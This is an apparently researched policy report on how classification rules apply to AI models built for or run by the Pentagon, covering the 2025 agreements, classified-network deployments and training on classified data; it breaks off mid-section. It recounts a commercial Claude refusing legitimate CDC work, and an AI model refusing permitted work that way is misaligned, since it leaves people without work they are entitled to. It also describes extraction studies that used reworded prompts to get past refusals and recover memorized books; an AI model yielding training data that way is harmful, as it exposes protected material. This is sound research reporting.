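Later versions of the agreements added new deliverables, and the government redacted their descriptions on both grounds. The Intercept does not report which ground applied to which words, and both could easily apply to some deliverables. If a company agreed to test its model on intelligence reports, for example, the Pentagon might want to keep the subject of the reports secret, while the company might want to protect its testing method. So the amount of redacted text is a poor measure of how much of the work was classified.

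Some of the released text may also never have been part of a signed agreement. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of OpenAI's agreement, P00003. Its deliverables included the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", and it defined these models as ones designed for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected this wording. The request had asked for signed documents only, and none of the released pages was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version. A paper that both sides signed on February 6, 2026 shows that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003, but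 which version is disputed. On September 13, Udinmwen (2026) still described the language as disputed in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*.

If the Pentagon released one draft by mistake, it may have released others. Wording that appears in all four agreements, such as the provision on information sharing, is safer to rely on than a clause from a single document. The heading about Mission Models is also fairly safe, because it appears in the version OpenAI signed on February 27. The government redacted all the text under it in that version, so the final definition of a Mission Model is unknown.

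### Which tasks could produce classified information

A task can produce classified information because the company builds on something already classified, or because an official classifies something new that the company made for the Pentagon. Each is much more likely for some tasks in the 2025 agreements than for others.

#### Scoping use cases

Anthropic expected to begin by working with the department to identify where AI could have the most impact. Most items on the resulting list would probably be harmless, such as help with procurement data or routine correspondence. The risk comes from the reasons for each item. If the list explained that the department wanted maintenance logs summarized because a third of an aircraft fleet could not fly, it would describe a weakness in a military system, which is one of the subjects the executive order allows officials to classify.

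A long list of use cases could also reveal more than its entries do separately. If twelve commands each asked for help translating the same rare language, the requests together would point to a region and perhaps to an operation. An official could classify the compiled list for that reason. Product managers at AI companies are used to collecting customer requests in one shared file, but doing so on this task would be a mistake.

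#### Threat briefings

The company's notes on a classified briefing carry the same classification as the briefing. It is less clear how to classify work the company does in response. Suppose officials tell a developer, in a Secret briefing, that a foreign intelligence service is using chatbots to write a particular kind of malicious code, and the developer then trains its commercial model to refuse requests for that code. Training examples that reproduce details from the briefing are Secret. Examples the developer writes from published malicious code probably are not, although an internal memo explaining why it targeted that kind of code might be.

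Companies that brief the Pentagon may present findings from their own business. Google, for example, can learn how hostile groups use AI by watching for abuse of its services, which it does to protect its business. It does not lose control of those findings by presenting them in a classified room. But an official could classify the slides Google wrote for the briefing, or the conclusions it drew at the Pentagon's request, because Google produced them for the government. Google's own earlier records would stay outside the classification rules, so it would be wise to date them and keep them separate from the slides.

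#### Risk forecasting

All four agreements called for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies would predict the dangers of their unreleased models and features. The stated purpose was to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Of the tasks in the agreements, this one probably draws most on the companies' most valuable private knowledge, because a useful forecast would have to use internal test results and plans for the next model.

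Suppose a company draws on its own pre-release tests to write the Pentagon a forecast of how an adversary could use the company's next model to find flaws in power station control software. An official could reasonably classify the forecast, since the company wrote it for the government and it concerns a threat to national infrastructure. The test results would still belong to the company, but its staff would have to be careful not to reveal the Pentagon's interest or the Pentagon's assessment of the danger when discussing them.

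If forecasts were classified, independent researchers without clearances could not check them, so a weak forecast could influence military plans for years before anybody outside the government challenged it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the forecasts AI companies have offered so far contain little evidence and tend to emphasize risks that suit the companies. She would rather rely on independent assessments.

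Tabletop exercises carry similar risks. A scenario about an invented country is usually unclassified, but one that follows a real war plan is classified from the start. Notes on how the company's engineers proposed to respond are also classified if they reveal the plan.

#### Building prototypes

Anthropic also planned to develop "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data". A prototype's classification depends heavily on that data, much of which need not be classified. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that the company would work with its cloud partners to meet the department's requirements for information "at the controlled unclassified level and above". A company would not need a facility clearance to build a prototype from controlled unclassified information alone.

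The test sets that the Pentagon supplies deserve as much attention as the training data, because they show what a military user wants the model to do and what the user considers a good answer. An agentic prototype adds another risk, because it needs a list of the databases it may search and the actions it may take. Even if each database is unclassified, a diagram of how a headquarters connects them could reveal how the headquarters makes decisions.

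If a company tries three designs and delivers one, the two failed prototypes may still contain Pentagon data or show where an approach does not work. An engineer who moves to a commercial team may remember those failures better than the design the company delivered.

#### Refining models

Refinement has the greatest potential to affect commercial products. In all four agreements, the Pentagon hoped that the exchange of information would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models to address real-world challenges", such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Read literally, this wording covers the companies' main models as well as the prototypes.

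Refinement can mean several things. If a Pentagon tester reports that a model misreads military map coordinates, the company might correct the error in its next public release, or it might train a separate version for the Pentagon and leave the public model alone. Correcting the public model is cheaper and improves it for every customer, but it also puts work done at the Pentagon's request into a commercial product.

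Correcting map coordinates doesn't require secrecy. A report that the model often fails to recognize a certain missile launcher in satellite photographs is much more sensitive, because an adversary could use it to hide the launcher. The report would probably be classified, and so would training examples meant to correct the failure, if they revealed it. A model fine-tuned on those examples could also pose a risk. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that unapproved people can sometimes extract the data used to fine-tune a language model by observing its predictions. That gives an official a reason to classify the fine-tuned weights, even if the company never intends to release them.

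### Two readings of "produced for" the government

The executive order does not define "produced for", and the 2025 agreements are a good test case for what the phrase might mean when applied to a model.

Read narrowly, the phrase covers what the company must deliver under the agreement, such as reports, briefings and prototypes, and anything it builds from classified inputs. Read broadly, it also covers any model the company refines for the agency, even if the inputs were unclassified and the agency never receives the weights. On either reading, an official could classify the model only if the order's other conditions held.

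Suppose the company's own staff make the correction to map coordinates by writing 2,000 unclassified training examples and using them to improve the main commercial model. The Pentagon's prototype then uses this model through a network connection. On the narrow reading, the company produced the prototype for the government and the model for its customers in general. On the broad reading, it produced the improved model partly for the government, so the government has an interest in a product that millions of people use.

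#### What the data-rights terms can show

Data-rights terms determine what the government may do with the technical data and software it pays for. In ordinary Pentagon contracts, these rights usually depend on who funded the development. The government gets unlimited rights to use and share what it funded entirely, rights for government purposes to what both sides funded, and much narrower rights to what the company funded alone. For commercial software, it generally accepts the same license as other customers. The company normally remains the owner in all these cases.

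These standard terms do not apply automatically to a prototype agreement, and The Intercept's account includes no data-rights terms from any of the four. The companies may have negotiated better terms than the standard ones, or given up more than they wanted. The little that is public favors the companies. The Anthropic official who spoke to DefenseScoop said that "we do not share our model weights". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's former AI center, told the same outlet that getting raw weights would be "a big deal" for the government, because it could do far more with them than with access to the model alone. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to DefenseScoop's questions.

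If Anthropic does not hand over its weights, they are not a deliverable, so the narrow reading excludes them unless Anthropic trained them on classified inputs. The size of the first payments supports the same conclusion. A payment of $2 million is a very small part of what a frontier model costs to develop, so it would be odd to describe the model as produced for the Pentagon on that basis.

But data rights cannot settle the question, because a company can hold full title to something it produced for an agency. Data-rights terms are better evidence of what the two sides thought the agency was buying. If an agreement gave the Pentagon only a license to use a commercial model, that would suggest the model itself was not part of the commissioned work.

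#### What the models' commercial origin can show

The history of the models also supports the narrow reading, at least for their commercial versions. CDAO described its policy as a "commercial-first approach" and wrote of using "commercially available solutions". According to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude through the software company Palantir since November 2024, eight months before Anthropic signed its agreement with the Pentagon. The Claude models they used before the agreement therefore could not have been produced under it.

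Special versions for the government are a harder case. Anthropic called its Claude Gov models "custom built for national security customers", and said in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it had developed models to help the department protect national security. An official could quote both statements in support of the broad reading. However, the department had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, so the July agreement did not commission the original version. A company can also design a product for government buyers at its own expense, hoping to sell it to them, which is different from producing it on the government's behalf.

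Claude Gov also shows that the government can control some information about a model without controlling the model. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* explains that Anthropic can monitor the commercial Claude in real time but cannot do so with Claude Gov or access its records of risks. The government probably controls those records, along with the users' prompts and the model's answers, but it does not control Anthropic's knowledge of how it trained the model.

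#### Where each reading goes wrong

The broad reading has some support in the order's text, which does not mention delivery. A government employee's unfinished draft is still something the government produced, and a contractor's unfinished work for an agency is arguably no different. The funding also supports this reading, because the Pentagon used its research and development budget to pay for prototypes and, at least in OpenAI's later versions, for refining models. It was paying for development work as well as access to a finished product.

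The broad reading, though, covers too much if taken to its limit. AI companies improve their models in response to complaints from banks, hospitals and software firms, and nobody would say that a model was produced for a bank because the company corrected it after the bank complained. If a single correction for the Pentagon were enough, the government would soon have an interest in every later version, since each version builds on the last. Nothing in the executive order suggests that it reaches that far into private products.

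The narrow reading excludes too much. Suppose the Pentagon pays a company to fine-tune a separate model for analyzing satellite images, using unclassified pictures, and the company keeps the weights on its own servers and provides only answers. A strict version of the narrow reading would exclude the weights, because the company neither delivered them nor built them from classified inputs. Yet the model exists only because the Pentagon paid for it, and a company should not be able to avoid the classification rules by choosing where to store the weights.

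The most defensible position is between the two. It treats a separate version that the agency pays for as produced for the government, wherever the weights are stored, but not the base model or general improvements to it, unless they incorporate classified information. OpenAI's Mission Models would probably count as produced for the government if they are separate versions, since the Pentagon listed their refinement as a deliverable. The answer is less clear if the name refers to OpenAI's ordinary models with different settings.

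This position doesn't settle what happens when a lesson from the separate version improves the commercial one. While tuning the satellite model, an engineer might discover that showing it each image at three sizes reduces errors by a tenth. The Pentagon paid for that work, but the method would help any customer that uses images. The method could be classified under the broad reading, but under the narrow one only if it appears in a report that the company has to deliver. The company could settle this in advance with a term stating that general methods discovered during the work belong to it and are unclassified. Without such a term, the Pentagon would be the first to decide whether the method is classified.

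## Commercial models running on classified networks

Several of the companies that signed the 2025 agreements also have models running on the government's classified networks. These models are versions of products the companies sell to the public. Running a model on a classified network does not by itself make the model classified. The network's rules restrict the copy of the weights on the network, along with the prompts, answers and records that accumulate as it is used, but they do not restrict an identical copy on the developer's own servers.

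### From Claude Gov to the May 2026 agreements

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company as the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, for about three months when Anthropic announced it in June 2025. A person familiar with the product said it could run in Top Secret environments (Nextgov/FCW, *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

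OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and it soon added Oracle. The list includes both AI developers and companies that rent out the data centers where models run. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives their purpose as "lawful operational use". Little is public about the terms, so The Decoder, in *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, had to presume that the other seven companies had accepted the same conditions of use as OpenAI.

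Anthropic is missing from the list because it refused to drop contractual limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. On August 27, the California court held one designation unlawful, and on September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the rulings can coexist because the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the D.C. Circuit case covers manipulation by "any person". The California injunction remains in force, but the Pentagon may still exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to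 rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

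### Cloud impact levels

The May agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* describes these levels as security categories for cloud computing systems under the Defense Information Systems Agency. Levels 4 and 5 are for unclassified work, including work with controlled unclassified information. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret.

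Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as supporting "highly restricted data", which does not correspond to any of the three classification levels. Level 7 may well include Top Secret material, but the phrase alone does not establish that.

An impact level describes the system a model runs on and what information that system may hold. It is based on the system's physical security, networks and staff, and assigning it doesn't require anyone to decide that the model's weights are secret. In June 2025, the government authorized Claude for work at levels 4 and 5. If an agency later loaded the same weights onto a level 6 system, the precautions around them would become much stricter.

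### The copy on the network and the copy outside

The operating manual in the Code of Federal Regulations defines classified information as information that someone has determined, under the executive order or the Atomic Energy Act, to need protection, and has designated accordingly. Copying a file onto a classified network does not involve that determination. If an official tried to classify the weights of a standard commercial model, the government would normally lack the necessary interest in them, because the company produced them for itself.

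Nothing in the executive order makes a model's weights classified merely because the model is loaded onto a classified network. This is clearest for models with public weights. NVIDIA, for example, lets anyone download its Nemotron models. If the Pentagon made a model's weights Secret by loading it onto a Secret network, thousands of people around the world would have classified information on their laptops.

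The copy on the network still has to stay there because it shares storage with classified files. Someone who picks up a drive from a Secret system cannot tell by looking at it what else the system wrote there, so security staff treat the drive, its backups and everything on them as Secret until an authorized review shows otherwise. Similarly, if a published dictionary were kept in a safe with Secret papers, a guard would want to check it for handwritten notes before anyone carried it out, even though its text is public.

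Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. The California order treats it as undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static, meaning that it does not change on its own. The system may store a user's prompt in a log or in temporary memory, but not in the weights. An engineer could check this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file on the network with one of the developer's original. If the two match, the file has gained no information from the network. The engineer would still need permission to take the file off the network, and would rarely have a reason to, since the developer already has the same file.

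Fine-tuning on the network is different because it changes the weights, and the plan to do this with classified data raises separate problems. The software around the model can also contain secrets. To answer questions about an agency's reports, a system may search an index of them, and the index is as secret as the reports. Standing instructions on which topics to flag may be secret too. A developer that calls its model unclassified should therefore make clear that it means the weights and not the whole installation.

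### Moving files on and off the network

New models come onto a classified network from outside. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model as it would ordinary software, so it has to train and supply a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. The main concern at this stage is whether the incoming files could do harm, because nothing secret is leaving the network.

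Moving files off a classified system requires much more scrutiny than moving them onto one. Section 117.18 of the operating manual sets the security requirements for a contractor's own systems, and the agency that supervises the contractor's security must authorize a system before it handles classified information. Guidance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency allows contractors to move less sensitive files off a classified system through an approved procedure called assured file transfer. A trained employee reviews the file, including any hidden data, and copies it to fresh media. The government's own networks have separate rules with a similar purpose.

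The procedure suits short text files. A reviewer can read a one-page description of a software crash in a few minutes and remove the name of the operation during which it happened. A month of logs from a busy model could run to millions of lines, and a single prompt among them might identify a human source. A search for known code words could miss a secret expressed in ordinary language. Weights tuned on the network are even harder to review.

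The rules also cover people who maintain these systems, even if they never open a classified document. The Code of Federal Regulations defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". The rules apply even to work that doesn't require such knowledge if physical barriers cannot prevent a worker from seeing or hearing the information. A technician who replaces a fan beside a screen showing classified prompts could therefore need a clearance.

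### Prompts, outputs, logs and error reports

A prompt takes its classification from its content. If an analyst on a Secret network asks for a translation of a newspaper article, the article remains unclassified. But the analyst could reveal sensitive information by adding that a particular commander needs the translation before Thursday. The network's handling rules apply to the whole prompt until someone reviews it for release.

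The model's output may be more sensitive than the prompt. A summary of a Secret report is normally Secret, like any other document derived from it. A compilation of unclassified facts can also be classified if the combination reveals something sensitive, and a model can quickly produce such a combination without the analyst noticing.

A log can reveal more than any single entry in it. Claude Gov has a limited monitoring system that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block the prompt or change the model's answer. One score without its prompt probably reveals very little, but several thousand scores with dates, times and unit names could show when a headquarters began planning a cyber operation. An agency could release an average score for the whole department far more safely than the full log.

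An error report may combine a general software fault, such as a crash on documents of more than 400 pages, with details of the mission in which it appeared. The writer can help the developer a great deal by describing the two separately. If both appear in the same sentence, the developer may have to wait while a reviewer separates them.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one deployment in unusual detail, though it is the company's own account and quotes only parts of the contract. OpenAI deploys its models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", such as computers carried on drones. It runs its own safety system, which it calls a safety stack, and keeps full discretion over it. The company also promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety and alignment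 researchers will be "in the loop".

To handle Secret prompts, the model, including its weights and safety software, must be on cloud systems approved for Secret information, not on OpenAI's ordinary public service. Keeping the model off edge devices means fewer copies exist, and those copies sit in data centers, where staff can replace them more easily. It does not make the prompts visible to OpenAI's ordinary employees in San Francisco.

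The safety system includes "classifiers", which are machine-learning programs that sort text into categories and are unrelated to security classification. OpenAI expects to run and update them so that it can verify for itself that the Pentagon is not crossing three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. If a classifier flags a Secret prompt as possible surveillance of Americans, an alert that quotes the prompt is also Secret. Only a person with the right clearance and a need to know may read it, and only in an approved place.

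This makes OpenAI's verification less independent than the word "verification" suggests. The government decides who receives a clearance, and it can limit what cleared researchers see by deciding what they need to know. OpenAI might still learn a good deal if the agreement guarantees its researchers access to alerts, but the published excerpts contain no such guarantee. They also don't explain how a researcher could report a suspected breach to executives who lack clearances. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, but it would need a way to learn of the breach first.

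The company added language on March 2 that bars intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also reported the Pentagon's assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. A planned working group of AI labs, cloud providers and Pentagon officials could give the companies another way to discuss recurring problems. The group will be more useful for fixing models if officials describe concrete failures rather than only general themes.

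### What developers can learn about failures

Anthropic's position with Claude Gov was more restricted than the one OpenAI describes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores, or alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic did not perform or supervise the Pentagon's evaluations and only responded to feedback and requests. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that any cleared engineers who worked with a deployed model would get their access solely from the Pentagon and work under its oversight.

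Fixing a model's problems is much easier when the customer's work is unclassified. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic found out, it worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. With an unclassified customer, engineers can usually read the refused prompts and test the fix on them. Had the refusals happened on a Secret network, Anthropic's uncleared engineers might have been told only that the model was refusing legitimate work on disease outbreaks.

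A developer can recover some of the lost detail without seeing the logs. A Pentagon tester could rewrite a failing prompt with invented names and places, confirm that the model still fails, and send the new prompt to the developer after review. This would work well if the model confuses two date formats, but badly if the fault appears only with real radar data, because an invented example may not reproduce the fault and an accurate one may be classified.

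Cleared engineers can investigate such a fault on the network. They may find the cause quickly, but the agency's classification guide and the way the company separates its staff determine what they can tell colleagues outside and what they can use in the commercial model. These engineers may therefore know about a serious weakness in the model for months while the team training the next version does not.

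Sometimes a developer learns how its model performs on classified networks only from a remark in the press. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense in charge of research, told reporters that users of the military's Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending the decision to replace Anthropic and gave no test results. Anthropic's engineers can learn almost nothing from his comment about which tasks Claude did badly, and the evaluations that could show them may be classified.

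### Standard and customized models

A supplier can adapt a model for the government without changing its weights, by changing the safety software around it or just the conditions of use in the contract. If only these differ, the government is running the standard model, and its weights have the same classification status as the commercial copy's. Further training produces different weights, and whether those are classified depends on who commissioned the training and what went into it.

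Claude Gov has more limited monitoring than the commercial Claude, and its conditions of use allow more, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It was also trained differently. Anthropic says in its brief that the models "are trained for superior handling of classified materials", which standard versions may refuse to work with.

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the company built the models using "direct feedback" from government customers and put them through the same safety testing as its other models. It also says the models refuse less when given classified information and are better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, at languages and dialects that matter to national security, and at interpreting cybersecurity data.

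None of these improvements required classified training data. To stop a model from refusing documents marked Secret, engineers could write fictional reports, add the usual markings and train the model to summarize them. They could train it on public broadcasts to improve its understanding of a dialect. But a customer's feedback might have been classified if it described the model failing on a particular intercepted conversation. Anthropic has not published a list of the training data, so the public record does not establish whether Claude Gov contains classified information.

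The limits on access to Claude Gov are also weak evidence that its weights are classified. Anthropic's announcement limits access to people who work in classified environments, but a company can restrict its product for commercial or safety reasons. The California order describes an August 2025 agreement to deliver Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. If this is the product in the announcement, Anthropic was prepared to supply the models to many offices that do not use classified networks, which would be hard to reconcile with classified weights. But the order may be using the name loosely for another government product.

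Anthropic's training choices had legal consequences even though the company could not reach its models after delivery. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority noted Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". In the judges' view, a restriction trained into the weights could limit military operations without any remote access. The same is true of any supplier's model, since anything trained into it before delivery remains when it runs on the network.

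Much less is public about how OpenAI, Google and xAI made the versions they supply to the government. OpenAI says it is not providing models with their guardrails off or without safety training. That still leaves room for other special versions, such as a model with extra training on military vocabulary. DefenseScoop described the models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, as "government-tuned". The phrase could mean further training or just different settings, and it is not evidence that anyone used classified data.

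### Removing a supplier's copies

On March 5, 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by September 1. On September 10, Michael said the move away from Anthropic's products was about 90 percent complete and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Work on Maven, which Palantir supplies, had moved to other models months earlier.

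Anthropic could not have removed the models itself. According to its brief, there is "no back door or remote kill switch", and its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to disable a running model. The department, its contractors and the cloud providers therefore have to remove them. The order to stop using a product does not specify what happens to each stored copy, and Michael's remarks and the court papers do not show whether staff erased the weights, archived them or destroyed the drives.

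Erasing the weights is the simplest option if the system will keep running another company's model. The drives stay inside the classified facility, and new files eventually overwrite the old ones. If a drive leaves the facility, staff have to clear or destroy it under the rules for classified storage. Sending the weights back to Anthropic would serve little purpose, since the company already has the originals and would be receiving media that had been inside a classified system.

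The Pentagon might have a good reason to keep an archived copy of a model. If an inquiry examined a targeting recommendation that an analyst made with Claude's help, investigators might want to run the same prompt on the same version of the model. Anthropic may still have those weights, but someone would have to load them onto a classified system again before investigators could use a classified prompt. A developer, however, would want proof that no unlicensed copies of its most valuable product remained. It could ask for a written certificate of deletion, but it could not verify the deletion without access to the network.

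After a model's weights are removed, its prompts, answers and logs remain government records at whatever level their contents require. Any that a contractor holds come under the usual close-out rules. A copy fine-tuned on Secret reports needs a separate decision about whether to keep or destroy it, because the developer has no identical copy outside the classified network.

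## The plan to train models on classified data

A commercial model on a classified network can read a Secret report that a user gives it without its weights changing. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing having AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Training would change the weights, so the copy on the network would no longer match the one the developer sells to the public. Unless a classification guide settles the matter, the classification status of the changed weights depends on the definition of derivative classification, specifically the words "generate in new form", which long predate large language models.

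### The proposal and what has happened since

According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data center on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company employees would see it only in rare cases, and only with clearances. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon would test how well models perform with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

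Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* named OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants and said Anthropic might be left out because of its dispute with the government. It said the Pentagon hopes for better answers about situations that resemble past events the public never heard about. Both accounts say who would own the data, but neither says who would own the trained weights. A developer should want that in writing, since ordinary training would mix its most valuable product with the government's secrets in one file.

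By early December 2026, neither the Pentagon nor any developer appeared to have announced that such training had begun. The redacted text on "Mission Models" in OpenAI's agreement of February 27 could concern classified training data or something much more ordinary. The Intercept found a clause in the same agreement under which OpenAI will embed engineers in the military, including at combatant commands. Those engineers may see classified material fairly often, so the "rare cases" in the March plan probably refer only to access to the training data.

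The agreements of May 2026 gave the Pentagon another way to train models on classified data. NVIDIA contributed its open Nemotron models, and TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that users can inspect and modify them. The Pentagon's own staff could fine-tune such a model on Secret reports without telling NVIDIA.

Two later announcements resemble the March plan but may be unrelated to it. At the end of August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* gives their accreditation as Impact Level 5, which is too low for a model with Secret weights. On December 1, the data company Scale AI said it had fine-tuned a small open model to write intelligence reports for a Pentagon customer. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready*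 (2026) reports better results than workflows built on frontier models, at less than 1 percent of the cost, on devices that officers can carry into areas without communications. The company does not say whether the training data were classified. If they were, losing one of these devices could mean losing classified material, depending on whether training on classified data makes a model's weights classified.

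### Whether weights hold information "in new form"

Suppose the Pentagon trains a copy of a commercial model on several thousand Secret reports, and the Pentagon's classification guide does not mention the model's weights. The government clearly has the interest the executive order requires. It commissioned the work and supplied the data, and even the narrow reading of "produced for" covers things a company builds from classified inputs.

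An employee now has to label the new file based on the markings on its sources. This procedure is hard to apply to a training run, because nobody decides how each sentence in a report will influence the model's weights. But the engineer who chose the reports and started the run can see their markings. The difficulty is determining whether the run's output contains the information in those reports.

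A trained model's file can contain classified information even though it is only a long list of numbers and no single number reveals anything. No single pixel of a Secret satellite photograph reveals anything either, and a compressed copy of a Secret report is still Secret even though it looks like nonsense until a program unpacks it.

Training can also be compared to encryption, which changes the form of information. Agencies send classified messages over public lines after encrypting them with approved equipment, because an eavesdropper without the key cannot recover the text. The change of form makes a difference only because the key is kept elsewhere. A model has no separate key, so anyone who has the weights and code can query it as often as they like.

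The better argument against classification is that skills learned from classified information are not themselves classified. An analyst who has read Secret reports for twenty years writes better reports than a newcomer, but the analyst's prose style is not classified. A model might likewise learn from the reports to put conclusions before evidence, distinguish "likely" from "almost certain", and format dates a certain way. If this is all it learned, the weights contain no classified statement for an employee to carry forward. The definition covers information that is already classified, not everything that improves through exposure to it.

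The executive order has no concept of a model inheriting classification from its training data, though some in the industry consider the matter settled. Everforth ECS, a contractor, writes on its website that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". A contractor can't make that a rule, but the company has a good reason for its view, which is that people can attack a model to get at its training data. By querying the model repeatedly, they may infer whether a particular item was in the training set or approximate an image from it. If they have the weights, they may reconstruct training data or work out properties such as the characteristics of a hidden sensor. The legal question therefore depends largely on how much of its training data a model retains and how much of that people can extract, which are experimental questions.

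### Measurements of memorization and extraction

The evidence comes from public text, mostly books and web pages, because researchers can compare a model's output with the original. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested models whose weights anyone can download. They split books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), gave a model each passage's first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability exceeded one half for about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book. The researchers also found that even the largest models they tested had not memorized most books, in whole or in part.

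Commercial models have filters and refusal training that might prevent this. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues tested four such models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They asked each model to continue a short passage from a book, and when it complied they kept asking it to go on. If a model refused at the start, they tried many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked. They then measured how much of the book the model reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks. For the first Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8 percent and Grok 3 returned 70.3 percent, both without altered requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned up to 95.8 percent of a book, but only after altered requests. GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4 percent.

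These results show that weights can contain long texts in a recoverable form, so an agency cannot treat a model as harmless merely because training is a statistical process. They are weaker evidence about an ordinary intelligence report, which does not appear thousands of times across the web as passages from Harry Potter do. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that models produced a sequence roughly a thousand times as often if it occurred ten times in the training data rather than once.

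The evidence favors the case against classification for text that a model sees once in a huge collection. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tried to tell whether a given document had been in a model's training data, which is easier than recovering its text. They trained many reference models of up to a billion parameters to learn how a model behaves with and without a document in its training data. In realistic settings, the attack ranked a document from the training set above one from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

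Fine-tuning on classified reports would fall somewhere between these cases, probably closer to the worrying one. The data set would be small, and engineers often train on a small set several times. Military reports also repeat one another, since each new assessment of an airfield copies much of the last. An adversary who stole the weights might already have part of a report and could prompt the model with it, much as Cooper and colleagues prompted theirs.

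Failure to extract a report is weak evidence that the report is absent. The 4 percent figure for GPT-4.1 measures only how much of the book one procedure could extract despite that model's refusals, and the weights may hold far more. Similarly, if an employee tests a model trained on Secret data for a week and finds nothing, the model may still contain Secret material that those tests missed. For text models fine-tuned on a modest number of reports, the sounder reading is therefore that the weights generate the reports' contents in new form, at least in part, and that the weights file takes the reports' classification. This argument weakens as the data set grows and contains less repetition.

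### An estimate of storage capacity

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model must have stored anything it could predict about them. Across models of different sizes, storage leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers in the weights). When the researchers trained models on more real text than this capacity could hold, the models retained less about each individual document and relied more on general patterns.

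English text can be compressed because a good model of the language can predict much of it. Claude Shannon estimated in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of new information. At 1 bit per character, a page of 3,000 characters can be stored in about 3,000 bits.

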